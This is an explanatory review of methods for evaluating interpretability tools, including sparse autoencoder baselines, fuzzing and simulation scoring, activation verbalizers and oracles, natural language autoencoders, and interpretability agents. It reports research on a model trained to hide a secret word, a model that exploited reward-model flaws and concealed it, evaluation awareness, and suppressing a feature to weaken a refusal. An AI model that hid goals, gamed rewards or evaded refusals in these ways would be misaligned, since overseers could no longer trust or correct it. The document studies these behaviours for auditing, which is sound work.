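Korznikov and colleagues scored each feature's description by having GPT-4o-mini judge which of 100 passages activated the feature. Scores averaged 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one with directions kept near random. They conclude that current measures can't certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, and present this as a criticism of the measures, not of autoencoders as such.

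The evidence is weaker than the headline claim that random baselines "match" trained autoencoders. The paper's summary compares the trained autoencoder with the best baseline on each measure, but no single baseline did that well on all of them. Over three repeated runs of several designs and layers, the trained versions were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. The description scores come from single runs.

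The limit on the directions also left the restricted autoencoder a lot of room to learn. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. If u is the starting direction and v is a useful direction at right angles to it, then 0.8u + 0.6v satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with v. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, editing fell only to 0.68 and probing to 0.64, which supports their case better than the results at 0.8 do.

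The random encoder is the most relevant baseline for descriptions, because a description score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Only about 30% of the random encoder's features scored above 0.7. Some random projections of a trained model's activations are therefore easy to describe, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found for BERT, but a trained encoder produces many more easily described features.

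Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, so they could check directly whether an autoencoder had found them. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as in real models, three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7% to 9% of the directions, mostly the frequent ones, yet explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth found 43%. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features either.

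### Scoring without reading the explanation

A control can also keep the trained model and remove the explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen tested how well a simple rule can do using only information about how a test item was built: the positions of the tokens, which of them are marked, and which passage they belong to. Such a rule is explanation-free because it uses neither the description nor the words of the passage.

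The number of marked tokens in a fuzzing item can reveal the correct answer. Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features with their descriptions and scores, uses a program that marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in the passage. Inactive passages have no such tokens, so the program marks randomly chosen ones instead. The number it marks is the average number of active tokens in the active passages, rounded up.

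The made-up unit in the loan classifier has an activation of 1 on "Postcode", 8 on "N7" and 3 on "£60,000". Three tokens are active, but only two reach 30% of the maximum. If every active passage looked like this one, active passages would have two marks and inactive ones three, and anyone could tell them apart by counting the marks.

Chen examined 1,001 stored runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Active passages averaged 1.9 marks and inactive ones 3.6. A rule that accepts a passage unless it has exactly n marks had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models given the descriptions.

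This rule has an unfair advantage because Chen gives it n. A second rule doesn't use n and rejects only the passages with the most marks in a run. It scored 0.905, and on 500 further features it scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models. On a small set of runs for Gemma 2 2B, the second rule's lead was too uncertain to support a conclusion. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them with a program that also reproduced the stored order of the items, which suggests that the reconstruction is right.

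Simulation tests contain other cues that a predictor can use without an explanation. Neuronpedia's stored passages for GPT-2 are usually 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.732. In OpenAI's data for GPT-2 XL, the five most activating passages come first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 elsewhere gives 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 didn't see the order, so it couldn't have used this cue, but the comparison shows how well a predictor can score without distinguishing between the tokens in a passage.

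For any rule that reads only the marks, there is a limit to how well it can do:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + d)

Here d is the total variation distance between the distributions of mark patterns in active and inactive passages. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if no pattern occurs in both kinds of passage. If 90% of active passages had one mark, while the other 10% and all inactive passages had two, d would be 0.9 and the best rule based on the number of marks would score 0.95.

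The formula also implies that making d equal to zero would fix the problem. Chen gave the inactive passages the same mark patterns as the active ones, and the counting rule's score fell to 0.499. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001 from its 0.861 on the unrepaired items, so it apparently hadn't been relying on the number of marks. A high score on the original items still doesn't prove that a scorer used the description, because it could have counted marks instead.

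### Swapping in the wrong explanation

Chen then built a cleaner simulation test, using 64-token passages cut so that the strongest activation could occur anywhere in them. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Over 49 features, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it read the right descriptions, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among the features. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019. These correlations are not comparable with the balanced accuracies for fuzzing, but they are good evidence that the descriptions contain information about the particular features they describe.

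Chen proposes that researchers report every score next to the best score that an explanation-free rule achieves on the same items. Let R be a set of such rules chosen in advance, and let

B = the highest score of any rule in R

A scorer's result then counts as evidence about an explanation e only if

score with e > B, and score with a shuffled explanation ≤ B

The stored fuzzing scores fail the first condition, since 0.838 is below 0.969. Jev's simulations pass both, because the best rule that always picks the same position scored 0.015 on the new passages. Scores that fail can't show whether the explanation is good or whether the scorer used it, though both may be true, as Llama's result on the repaired items shows.

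Passing the shuffled-explanation control doesn't show that an explanation describes anything the model learned. The feature for "trainers" in an untrained network would probably pass too, because its own description predicts its activations and the description of the feature for "papers" does not. To make a claim about learning, an evaluator therefore needs the random-network control as well.

Chen does not find that the cues led researchers to prefer the wrong autoencoder or the wrong features, which is where they would matter most. In the one published comparison between autoencoders that Chen could rescore, removing the mark cues changed the gap between the two by only 0.004, compared with a published gap of 0.03. Jev also ranked the 49 features fairly similarly on Neuronpedia's passages and on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But the test for distorted rankings was not very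 sensitive. When Chen planted a positional cue in half of a set of 43 features, the test failed to detect it in all 200 random draws.

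## Translating a model's activations into words

A verbalizer describes a single activation, computed by the target model at one point in one input, whereas a feature's description has to fit many texts. The verbalizer either describes the activation freely or answers a question about it. For example, an auditor could give it the loan classifier's activation at the end of an application and ask, "What is this decision based on?"

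The verbalizer might wrongly answer, "The applicant's high income," either because the activation still contains that figure or because the verbalizer has learned which factors lenders usually consider.

### Putting one model's activations into another

Researchers can take an activation from the target model, use it to replace the numbers for one token of a second language model's prompt, and let the second model continue as usual. If the prompt is "The country of origin for x" and the activation replaces x, the second model should complete the sentence with whatever country the activation indicates.

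Patchscopes and SelfIE translate activations into words without any training. They take the target model's activation at the last token of its input and insert it into a prompt for the verbalizer, the model that puts the activation into words. The verbalizer is usually a copy of the target model, so that both represent information in the same way. If it is a different model, researchers first have to fit a map from the target's activations to the verbalizer's.

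Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer on a dataset called LatentQA, which pairs activations with questions whose answers the researchers already know, for example because the target model's prompt contained an instruction to talk about quantum mechanics. LIT also gives the verbalizer more information by inserting the activations for every token of the input.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked whether these methods provide anything that an auditor could not get by prompting the target model. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B as target models, with a copy of each as its verbalizer.

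### A baseline that reads the text

Earlier studies had tested verbalizers on simple factual questions. The target model reads some text that mentions a country, say, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the activations. Other questions concern athletes' sports and positions, the origins of foods, the makers of products and the constellations of stars. Li and colleagues added a baseline, which is the same language model with the original text and the question but no activations. These are the average accuracies:

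| Method | What it receives | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | Activations for every token | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Baseline | The text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

LIT beat the baseline on some questions, such as which sport an athlete plays (with Llama 3, 0.84 against 0.76), but not overall. Patchscopes did worse, even though it had an advantage in the scoring because Li and colleagues inserted the activation into each of the verbalizer's layers in turn and counted it as correct if any of the outputs contained the right answer.

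This means a verbalizer can do well on these questions by using the activations to work out what the text was about, then answering from its own knowledge. The verbalizers still needed the activations, which were their only source of information about which country or athlete the text mentioned. The questions therefore test whether an activation still contains the input, but they can't show whether a verbalizer reveals anything else about the target model.

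### Rebuilding the text from the activations

This explanation works only if the activations contain enough of the text. Li and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 3 to reconstruct a passage from the activations in one middle layer, and tested it on the texts from the factual questions. The reconstructions were almost perfect when the copy was given the activations for every token, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. The best score with a single activation was 13. The phrase "released in the United States on May 2, 2003" was reconstructed with the right country but the wrong date.

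They then gave the reconstructed passages to an ordinary Llama 3 and asked it the same questions. Its accuracy averaged 0.64, the same as LIT's. When the passages were reconstructed from a single activation, it matched Patchscopes on about half of the question types. LIT may not work by reconstructing the text, but its scores aren't evidence that it does more than that.

### When the two models know different facts

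The best way to find out where an answer comes from is to give the target model and the verbalizer different knowledge. Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They had language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, then trained target models on these texts. The verbalizers never saw them.

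Li and colleagues used three versions of the facts. In the first, the facts suited the names, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. In the second, they shuffled the facts among the people, and Aziz came from France and liked skiing. In the third, they made everything up, including the names and places, so Gravos Brixuna came from Veloria and played Zephyrball.

The target model then read "My name is" followed by a name, and the verbalizer had to state that person's attributes from the activations. These are the results for the country, with Llama 3:

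| Facts the target model learned | LIT | Patchscopes | Text-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to the names | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Shuffled | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Made up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT does twice as well as the baseline in the first row, but the other rows suggest that it was inferring countries from people's names, not reading the target model's knowledge. Li and colleagues confirmed this by comparing LIT's answers about the model that had learned the shuffled facts with both sets of countries. The answers matched the shuffled country for 3% of people and the country that suited the name for 94%. If an auditor had used LIT to find out which country this model had learned for Mohammad Aziz, the answer would almost certainly have been Pakistan, although the model had learned France.

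Patchscopes scored slightly higher on the shuffled facts, naming the right sport for 24% of people. But it gets one attempt per layer, and there are few popular sports to guess from. An ordinary Llama 3 given the same number of attempts but no activations named the right sport for 19%.

Li and colleagues also reversed the mismatch by training the verbalizer, but not the target model, on made-up facts. LIT then gave the made-up answer for between 12% and 45% of people, depending on the attribute. An accurate translation of the target model's activations would have scored zero. Some of the matches will have been lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values.

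The experiments don't establish whether the activations contained the facts. When asked, the model that had learned the made-up facts stated them correctly 50% to 92% of the time, depending on the attribute. But a model may not retrieve a person's country until the text requires it, and "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't. In a follow-up with 200 made-up people, a simple classifier trained to read the attributes from the target model's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time, so the information may have been weak or absent. If it was absent, the verbalizer should not have given a confident answer, but no other method could have read the fact from the same activation either.

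Li and colleagues suggest testing future verbalizers on inputs where the target model and the verbalizer give different answers. These inputs would be chosen in the same way as the disagreement set, but with the verbalizer's own answers in place of the labels.

The wording of the question can also determine the answer. In one example, the target model had processed text about a New Zealand fifty-cent coin. LIT correctly identified the currency as the New Zealand dollar when the question presented the forint as a possibility, but answered that it was the shekel when the question presented the shekel as a certainty.

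### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers, which they call activation oracles, on a wider range of tasks than LIT and tested them on activations unlike those in training. Besides LatentQA, the training included classification questions and predicting the text around an activation, and each addition improved the results.

Oracles can help an auditor find information that a model does not reveal when asked. In one example from Karvonen and colleagues, the audited model had been trained to play Taboo, helping the user guess the word "tree" without saying it. An oracle that read the model's activations revealed both the goal and the word.

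This is better evidence than a question about currencies because the secret word isn't in the text. But a model playing Taboo gives hints, and someone who read enough of them could guess the word without seeing any activations. An oracle could do the same by reconstructing the hints, and one of its training tasks teaches it to reconstruct text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

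Auditors have also used oracles to check whether a model believes it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then asked again with the two options reversed and averaged the results. This cancels any bias toward the last option, but it can't show whether the oracle detected the model's belief or judged for itself using information about the prompt in the activation.

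In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by up to ten percentage points. The oracles also gave confident but false answers. When asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers suspect that such errors are harder to spot when the oracle is given a question, because it can base a plausible answer on the question itself.

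### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoder, the main proposal of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, removes the question. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a short English text.

It has two parts, both made from copies of the target model. The verbalizer V receives an activation h in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a description z, usually four or five short passages. The reconstructor R consists of the target model's layers up to the one that produced h. It reads only z and outputs an estimate of the activation, R(z). Training reduces the squared distance between h and R(z), and the researchers report the result as

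variance explained = 1 − E‖h − R(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many activations. Always guessing h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The reconstructor uses ordinary regression to learn to predict activations from descriptions. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that yield better reconstructions more likely.

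This objective doesn't require readable English. When the researchers started from plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the variance explained rose. They solved this with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text, each cut off at a random point, and summarised what a language model would need to be "thinking about" to predict the next words. The verbalizer then learned to produce these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activations from the summaries. This training alone gave a variance explained of 0.3 to 0.4.

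A penalty keeps later descriptions close to this style. In simplified form, the verbalizer's reward is

−‖h − R(z)‖² − β KL(V ‖ V₀)

where V₀ is the verbalizer just after the warm start. The KL divergence measures how far the current verbalizer's choice of words has moved from V₀'s, and β sets the price of moving. The result reads like English, and its meaning seems to be what the reconstructor uses, because paraphrasing a description or translating it into French reduced the variance explained only slightly.

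Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the warm-start summaries from the text, without seeing any activations, so they are guesses about what a model might compute from it. The verbalizer therefore begins by imitating another model's guesses, and it can learn about the target model only in the later training.

### What a good reconstruction shows

The target model and its input text fully determine an activation. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model's earlier layers, so it could largely recompute the activation from a description that quoted the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the descriptions are limited to under 500 tokens, so they can't fully quote longer texts.

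A short quotation from the end of a text can be enough to reconstruct much of the activation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of each text, with no description. It explained 0.64 of the variance. An autoencoder whose verbalizer read the activations at 12 positions explained about 0.8, and its descriptions typically quoted 11 tokens in a row. Descriptions from the standard design, which reads one position, quoted about three. A description could therefore explain 0.6 or 0.7 of the variance while giving little more than the end of the text.

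Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object more generally that a description can both identify an activation and explain what it does, but reconstruction rewards it for identifying the activation. For the loan classifier, a verbalizer might write, "The applicant lives in the north and earns £60,000. The model is about to approve because of the income." The first sentence may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, the false second sentence doesn't lower the score, and replacing "income" with "postcode" would make the description true without raising it.

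Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that reconstruction favours true claims. They deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, although the trend was noisy. Deleting false claims that were related to the text also worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld argue that this is what we would expect if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the right activation, whether or not a claim is true. They also note that all the claims in this test were about the input text, so it provides no evidence about claims such as "because of the income".

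Even the claims about the text are often wrong. When a model reads a passage about Korean historical records, the description of its activations may name a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. The rate of such errors stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several nearby tokens. This advice is sensible for claims that readers can check against the text, but false claims about how models work could recur just as reliably.

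Better reconstruction doesn't always bring better descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing tested throughout training whether descriptions revealed things such as when a book was written or which method a model used to solve a maths problem. Scores on every task rose during the first 100 rounds, but scores on these two then fell while reconstruction kept improving. The post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a larger decline, with the share of plausible explanations falling from 21% after initialisation to 7.6% at the end of training. When training started from implausible explanations instead, the share rose only from 0.08% to 0.7%. These results suggest that much of the plausibility comes from the initialisation, and that training for reconstruction does little to correct a bad one.

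Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce errors in the verbalizer's descriptions by having a language model act as a judge, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague, but doing it briefly at the end made them more accurate with little loss of detail. However, the judge could check only claims about the text and its likely continuation, and it was instructed to ignore claims about the model's inner state. The training therefore teaches the verbalizer to describe the data more accurately. It also made the verbalizer less sensitive to concepts the researchers had inserted into the activations.

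### Evidence that the descriptions depend on the model

That last test provides some of the clearest evidence in favour of these autoencoders. While Qwen3-8B processed ordinary web documents, Bazzani and Mossing added a vector for an unrelated concept to its activations and checked whether the descriptions mentioned the concept. The documents stayed the same, so a verbalizer that only recovered the text would not have mentioned it. The descriptions did mention the inserted concepts, and increasingly often over most of training. However, the vectors were as large as typical activations, so this shows only that a verbalizer can detect a strong signal.

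A secret word can be used to test whether a verbalizer detects something that training has put into a model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes twelve models that had learned to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without saying it. The verbalizers had been trained only on the original models, which had no secret words, but they still named the right word at 14% to 27% of positions. Similarly, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues found that an autoencoder often works on lightly retrained copies of its target model (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

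In Bazzani and Mossing's version of the test, descriptions mentioned the secret word far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else. The reply contains no hints at that point, so the verbalizers must have got the word from the activation rather than guessed it from hints. They recovered privileged information here, but failed to do so for the invented people. A likely reason is that the model has to use its secret word as soon as it starts to reply, but doesn't have to use Gravos Brixuna's country when it reads his name. The secrets are also common words, which a verbalizer can produce more easily than "Veloria".

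Bazzani and Mossing also asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the questions, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. This reverses the result of Li and colleagues' baseline. The text did contain the information, because the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. The verbalizer, unlike Qwen, had also been trained to pick out what matters in a text, so part of the descriptions' advantage may come from that training.

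The next kind of evidence comes from editing a description and seeing whether the model changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of the line, the descriptions already mentioned a rabbit, and the model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote a description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They ran the original and the edited versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

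Δ = R(z_edited) − R(z_original)

They then added a scaled copy of Δ to the model's activation at the line break. When the scale was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat".

Adding a vector built from the word "mouse" might make a model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt stated that even numbers would be rewarded, and the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the resulting vector difference at one token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. But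 the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words lead to states that affect the output. They deny that this validates the reconstruction score, because the explanation was tested by the change in the model's behaviour. They also question the researchers' conclusion that the description captured a belief about the reward, since the added vector might work like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. This seems right, but the autoencoder was still useful, because the researchers used its description to decide what to change.

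Descriptions can also lead researchers to evidence outside the model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which suggested that the model took the user to be a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

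Claims about what a model believes are harder to confirm in this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and counted the transcript if any description indicated that the model thought it was being tested. They counted 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never voiced such a suspicion. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial-sounding prompts or the format of a benchmark would produce the same pattern. The descriptions sometimes named the benchmark, which fits this explanation at least as well as it fits a belief about being tested, because a verbalizer that recovers the prompt could recognise a famous test by itself.

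A single activation may not contain enough information to answer some questions about a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen chose the marked answer, they wanted to know whether it would have made the same mistake without the mark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had earlier tested only whether the marks pointed to correct answers, which anyone can see from the text. Neither longer training nor a better design helped on Bazzani and Mossing's test. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done under other conditions.

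The most ambitious test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim. Researchers had trained it to exploit flaws in the reward models that score a model's answers during training, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of these flaws. Auditing agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the cause of the behaviour without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Some of the natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the Oxford study.

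The researchers had made this verbalizer by copying the altered model, so the verbalizer also knew about the study. Its answers could have come from its own knowledge, as with the invented people. That matters less here because the verbalizer got this knowledge from the target model, so an auditor who sees the study named has learned something true about what the target model knows. This doesn't show that the target model was using the study when it put chocolate in a recipe.

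## Agents that run experiments on a model

An agent with experimental tools can choose its own inputs, whereas an explainer that only reads evidence is limited to what the researchers happened to record. The agent observes some of the target model's outputs or activations, proposes hypotheses to explain them, and tests them with an experiment. It revises or drops the hypotheses that fail and repeats the process until it judges the evidence sufficient or runs out of attempts, then reports a conclusion. In a good experiment, the hypotheses predict different results, as the income and postcode rules do for a southern applicant who earns £60,000.

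The loop can go wrong at every step. The agent may miss an important input, misread a result, or report a hypothesis it started with. Someone who reads only the final description can't tell whether it came from the experiments.

### Functions with known answers

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested how well agents do this on more than 2,000 small functions that the researchers had built and whose workings they knew. The agent could run a function on any input but couldn't see its code.

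One function scored words by how closely they related to road transport. An agent based on GPT-4 began with everyday words and got a high score only for "car". It then tried "bus", which scored 0.98, and "boat" and "helicopter", which scored almost zero. It correctly concluded that the function responded to ground vehicles.

On another function, the agent chose a good experiment but misread the result. The function's output drops from 9.7 to 0.7 as the input rises from about 3 to 8. The agent ran the function on every whole number from −50 to 50, and the results included 8.05 for an input of 5 and 3.81 for 6. It then reported that the drop occurred for inputs between −6 and 0.

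The GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Agents based on Llama 2, a weaker model, often made up a function's outputs without running it.

Schwettmann and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a fixed set of examples without letting it run experiments. To score a description, they had another language model read it and choose which of three test items matched it, so random guessing would score about 0.33.

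| Type of function | Fixed examples only | Agent choosing its own inputs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to a concept | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Maps one fact to another | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

The agent did much worse on concepts when it had to choose its own first inputs than when it started from fixed examples, which always included two related to the concept. It tended to begin with words like "apple" and "dog", from which it could learn nothing about a function that responds to *The New York Times*.

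Agents could also miss small exceptions. One function returns the capital of any country outside Asia, but returns "undefined" for Asian countries. A language model already knows the capitals, so a few queries about European countries will seem to confirm that the function simply returns capitals. Only two of the ten test items for such a function came from the exception, so a description that missed it could still get eight right. The exception is the most informative part of the data, like the ten borrowers whose income and postcode disagree.

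In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) applied the loop to parts of real vision models. Their agent, MAIA, can generate and edit images, and look up the images that most activate a unit. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses a modified version of MAIA's interface. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent, instructed to conclude after 25 rounds, to label visual concepts.

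### Finding features and refining their descriptions

MAIA needs someone to choose the unit it will study. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) adds a second loop that looks for candidates.

The discovery loop starts from a request such as "find features related to Spanish". It runs groups of prompts through the target model, records how active each feature is, and tests statistically which features are more active in one group than in the others. A language model then screens the candidates. In a test on language families, it kept between 0.2% and 4.0% of them.

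The explanation loop takes one feature and several competing descriptions of it. For each description, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them all. It ranks the descriptions on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, averages the ranks, and writes new descriptions to try to fix the weakest results.

One feature shows why writing new prompts helps. Its original description was about knowledge and understanding, particularly of technology and troubleshooting. This description did well on detection, with an F1 score of 0.89, but prompts written to fit it activated the feature no more than the controls did. A refined description added that the text was in informal French, and its prompts activated the feature more than the controls by about 2.5 standard deviations. However, prompts for another refined description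 with almost the same wording activated the feature slightly less than their controls. With so few prompts, the result can depend heavily on which ones the agent writes.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared each feature's original description with four refined ones. They report that a refined description came first for about 80% of features when Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the refinements, but this is the rate we would expect if all five descriptions were equally good. With GPT-4o mini, the original came first for 34% to 39% of features, so it did better than a typical refined description. These win rates don't show that refinement helped. Comparing the original only with the final description would be a fairer test.

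The discovery loop finds features that differ between groups of text, but the model may not use those features. If an auditor compared approved and refused loan applications, a feature for high income would rank near the top even though the classifier ignores income. The system can change a feature's activation to see whether the output changes, but this step is optional and by default doesn't affect the ranking. In one example, suppressing a feature weakened the model's refusal of a request about explosives but not its refusal of an unrelated illicit request. This is some evidence that the feature contributed to the first refusal, though from very few prompts.

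The discovery loop can also miss features that matter. In a small model trained on Python code, it found two of the four neurons that other researchers had identified by hand. One of the neurons it missed responds to both single and double quotation marks, so that neuron's activity didn't distinguish the groups of prompts.

### Repeating published analyses

Real models rarely come with a list of correct answers, so evaluators often check whether an agent can reproduce what human experts found. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) did this with six published analyses of circuits, which are sets of attention heads and neuron layers that together perform a task.

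| Task | Components | Published roles |
|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient in "John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small | 18 | 6 |
| The same task, Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 |
| Complete a date range with a later year | 12 | 2 |
| Complete an acronym | 8 | 3 |
| State the colour of an object | 27 | 3 |
| State what is in a box | 64 | 4 |

The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components and had to work out what each one did. One tool showed which tokens a head attended to, and another translated a component's output into scores for possible next words. A third, called patching, replaced a component's output with its output on a different prompt and measured the effect on the answer. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, with an average of 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds per analysis of a component. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions, and GPT-5 matched the descriptions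 to the published roles.

For comparison, Haklay and colleagues ran the same tools on ten prompts per task and had Claude describe each component from the results in a single pass. This baseline did about as well as the agent. Either the agent's extra experiments added little, or the scoring couldn't detect what they added.

The scoring is suspect. In the date-range circuit, all eight attention heads have one published role and all four neuron layers have the other, so anyone who knows a component's type and the two roles can match the component to its role without an experiment. In the box circuit, 40 of the 64 entries have the same role.

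The scoring also ignores findings that go beyond the published answer. One head in GPT-2 Small copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. The agent tested it on new sentences, including one where a company sends a proposal to a client, and concluded that the head worked only for human names. This is a useful addition if true, but the judge can only compare the description with the published role. The single-pass baseline could not have made this discovery, and its score was no lower as a result.

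### When the expert answer is incomplete

An agent that disagrees with the published answer may not be mistaken. Earlier researchers called one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

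That is still a lot for one position among many, so the label has some basis. But an agent that accurately reported the head's behaviour could lose marks for not repeating the label.

The box circuit has a similar problem. Its prompts list several boxes and their contents, then ask about one box. The published analysis describes 40 heads as fetching the right object. Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 prompts. One head attended most to the right object on 90% of prompts, and another on only 2%. A third head most strongly promoted one of the wrong objects on 66% of prompts. Some of these heads may contribute in ways the tests didn't detect, but "fetches the right object" doesn't describe every head well.

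### Memorised papers and informed guesses

An agent can also match a published answer because that answer was in its training data. The recipient-naming circuit in GPT-2 Small is one of the best-known results in the field. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about it without giving it any experimental results, Claude named all 16 heads in five of the six published groups and gave their roles, with a couple of errors. GPT-5, which served as the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit.

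This was hard to notice from the agent's work. Claude never said it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions didn't use the paper's terms. Its answers weren't perfect either, although it could recite the circuit when asked directly. An evaluator who didn't test for memorisation could easily have mistaken the results for discoveries.

Claude did not recognise the box circuit, but given its name and one example prompt, it suggested that early heads would link objects to boxes, middle heads would move this information, and later heads would find the box in the question and copy out its contents. This broadly agrees with the published account. Any system that answers such questions has to connect objects to boxes and look one up, so a description at this level follows largely from the task. An explainer could guess the income rule for the bank's classifier in the same way.

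To test whether the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted its evidence on the recipient-naming task. They shuffled the numbers in each experimental result and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

When α is 0 the agent sees the true results, and when α is 1 it sees only noise. The agent's accuracy and the single-pass baseline's both fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7. A system that only recited the paper would have been unaffected, so both must have used the evidence.

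Accuracy barely changed at lower values of α, but this is harder to interpret. Suppose a head puts all its attention on one name. At α = 0.6, that name keeps a weight of 0.4, while a randomly chosen token usually gets 0.6, so the largest weight in a single result is usually wrong. The agent could still have found the real pattern by comparing many prompts, because only the true signal recurs. It could also have used its memory to decide which of the two weights was real. Haklay and colleagues don't claim that the test rules this out.

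### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swap the part of each head that determines where it looks and, separately, the part that determines what it copies. The distance between two heads is

distance = ½ (√JSD_look + √JSD_copy)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much a swap changes the model's probabilities for the next token.

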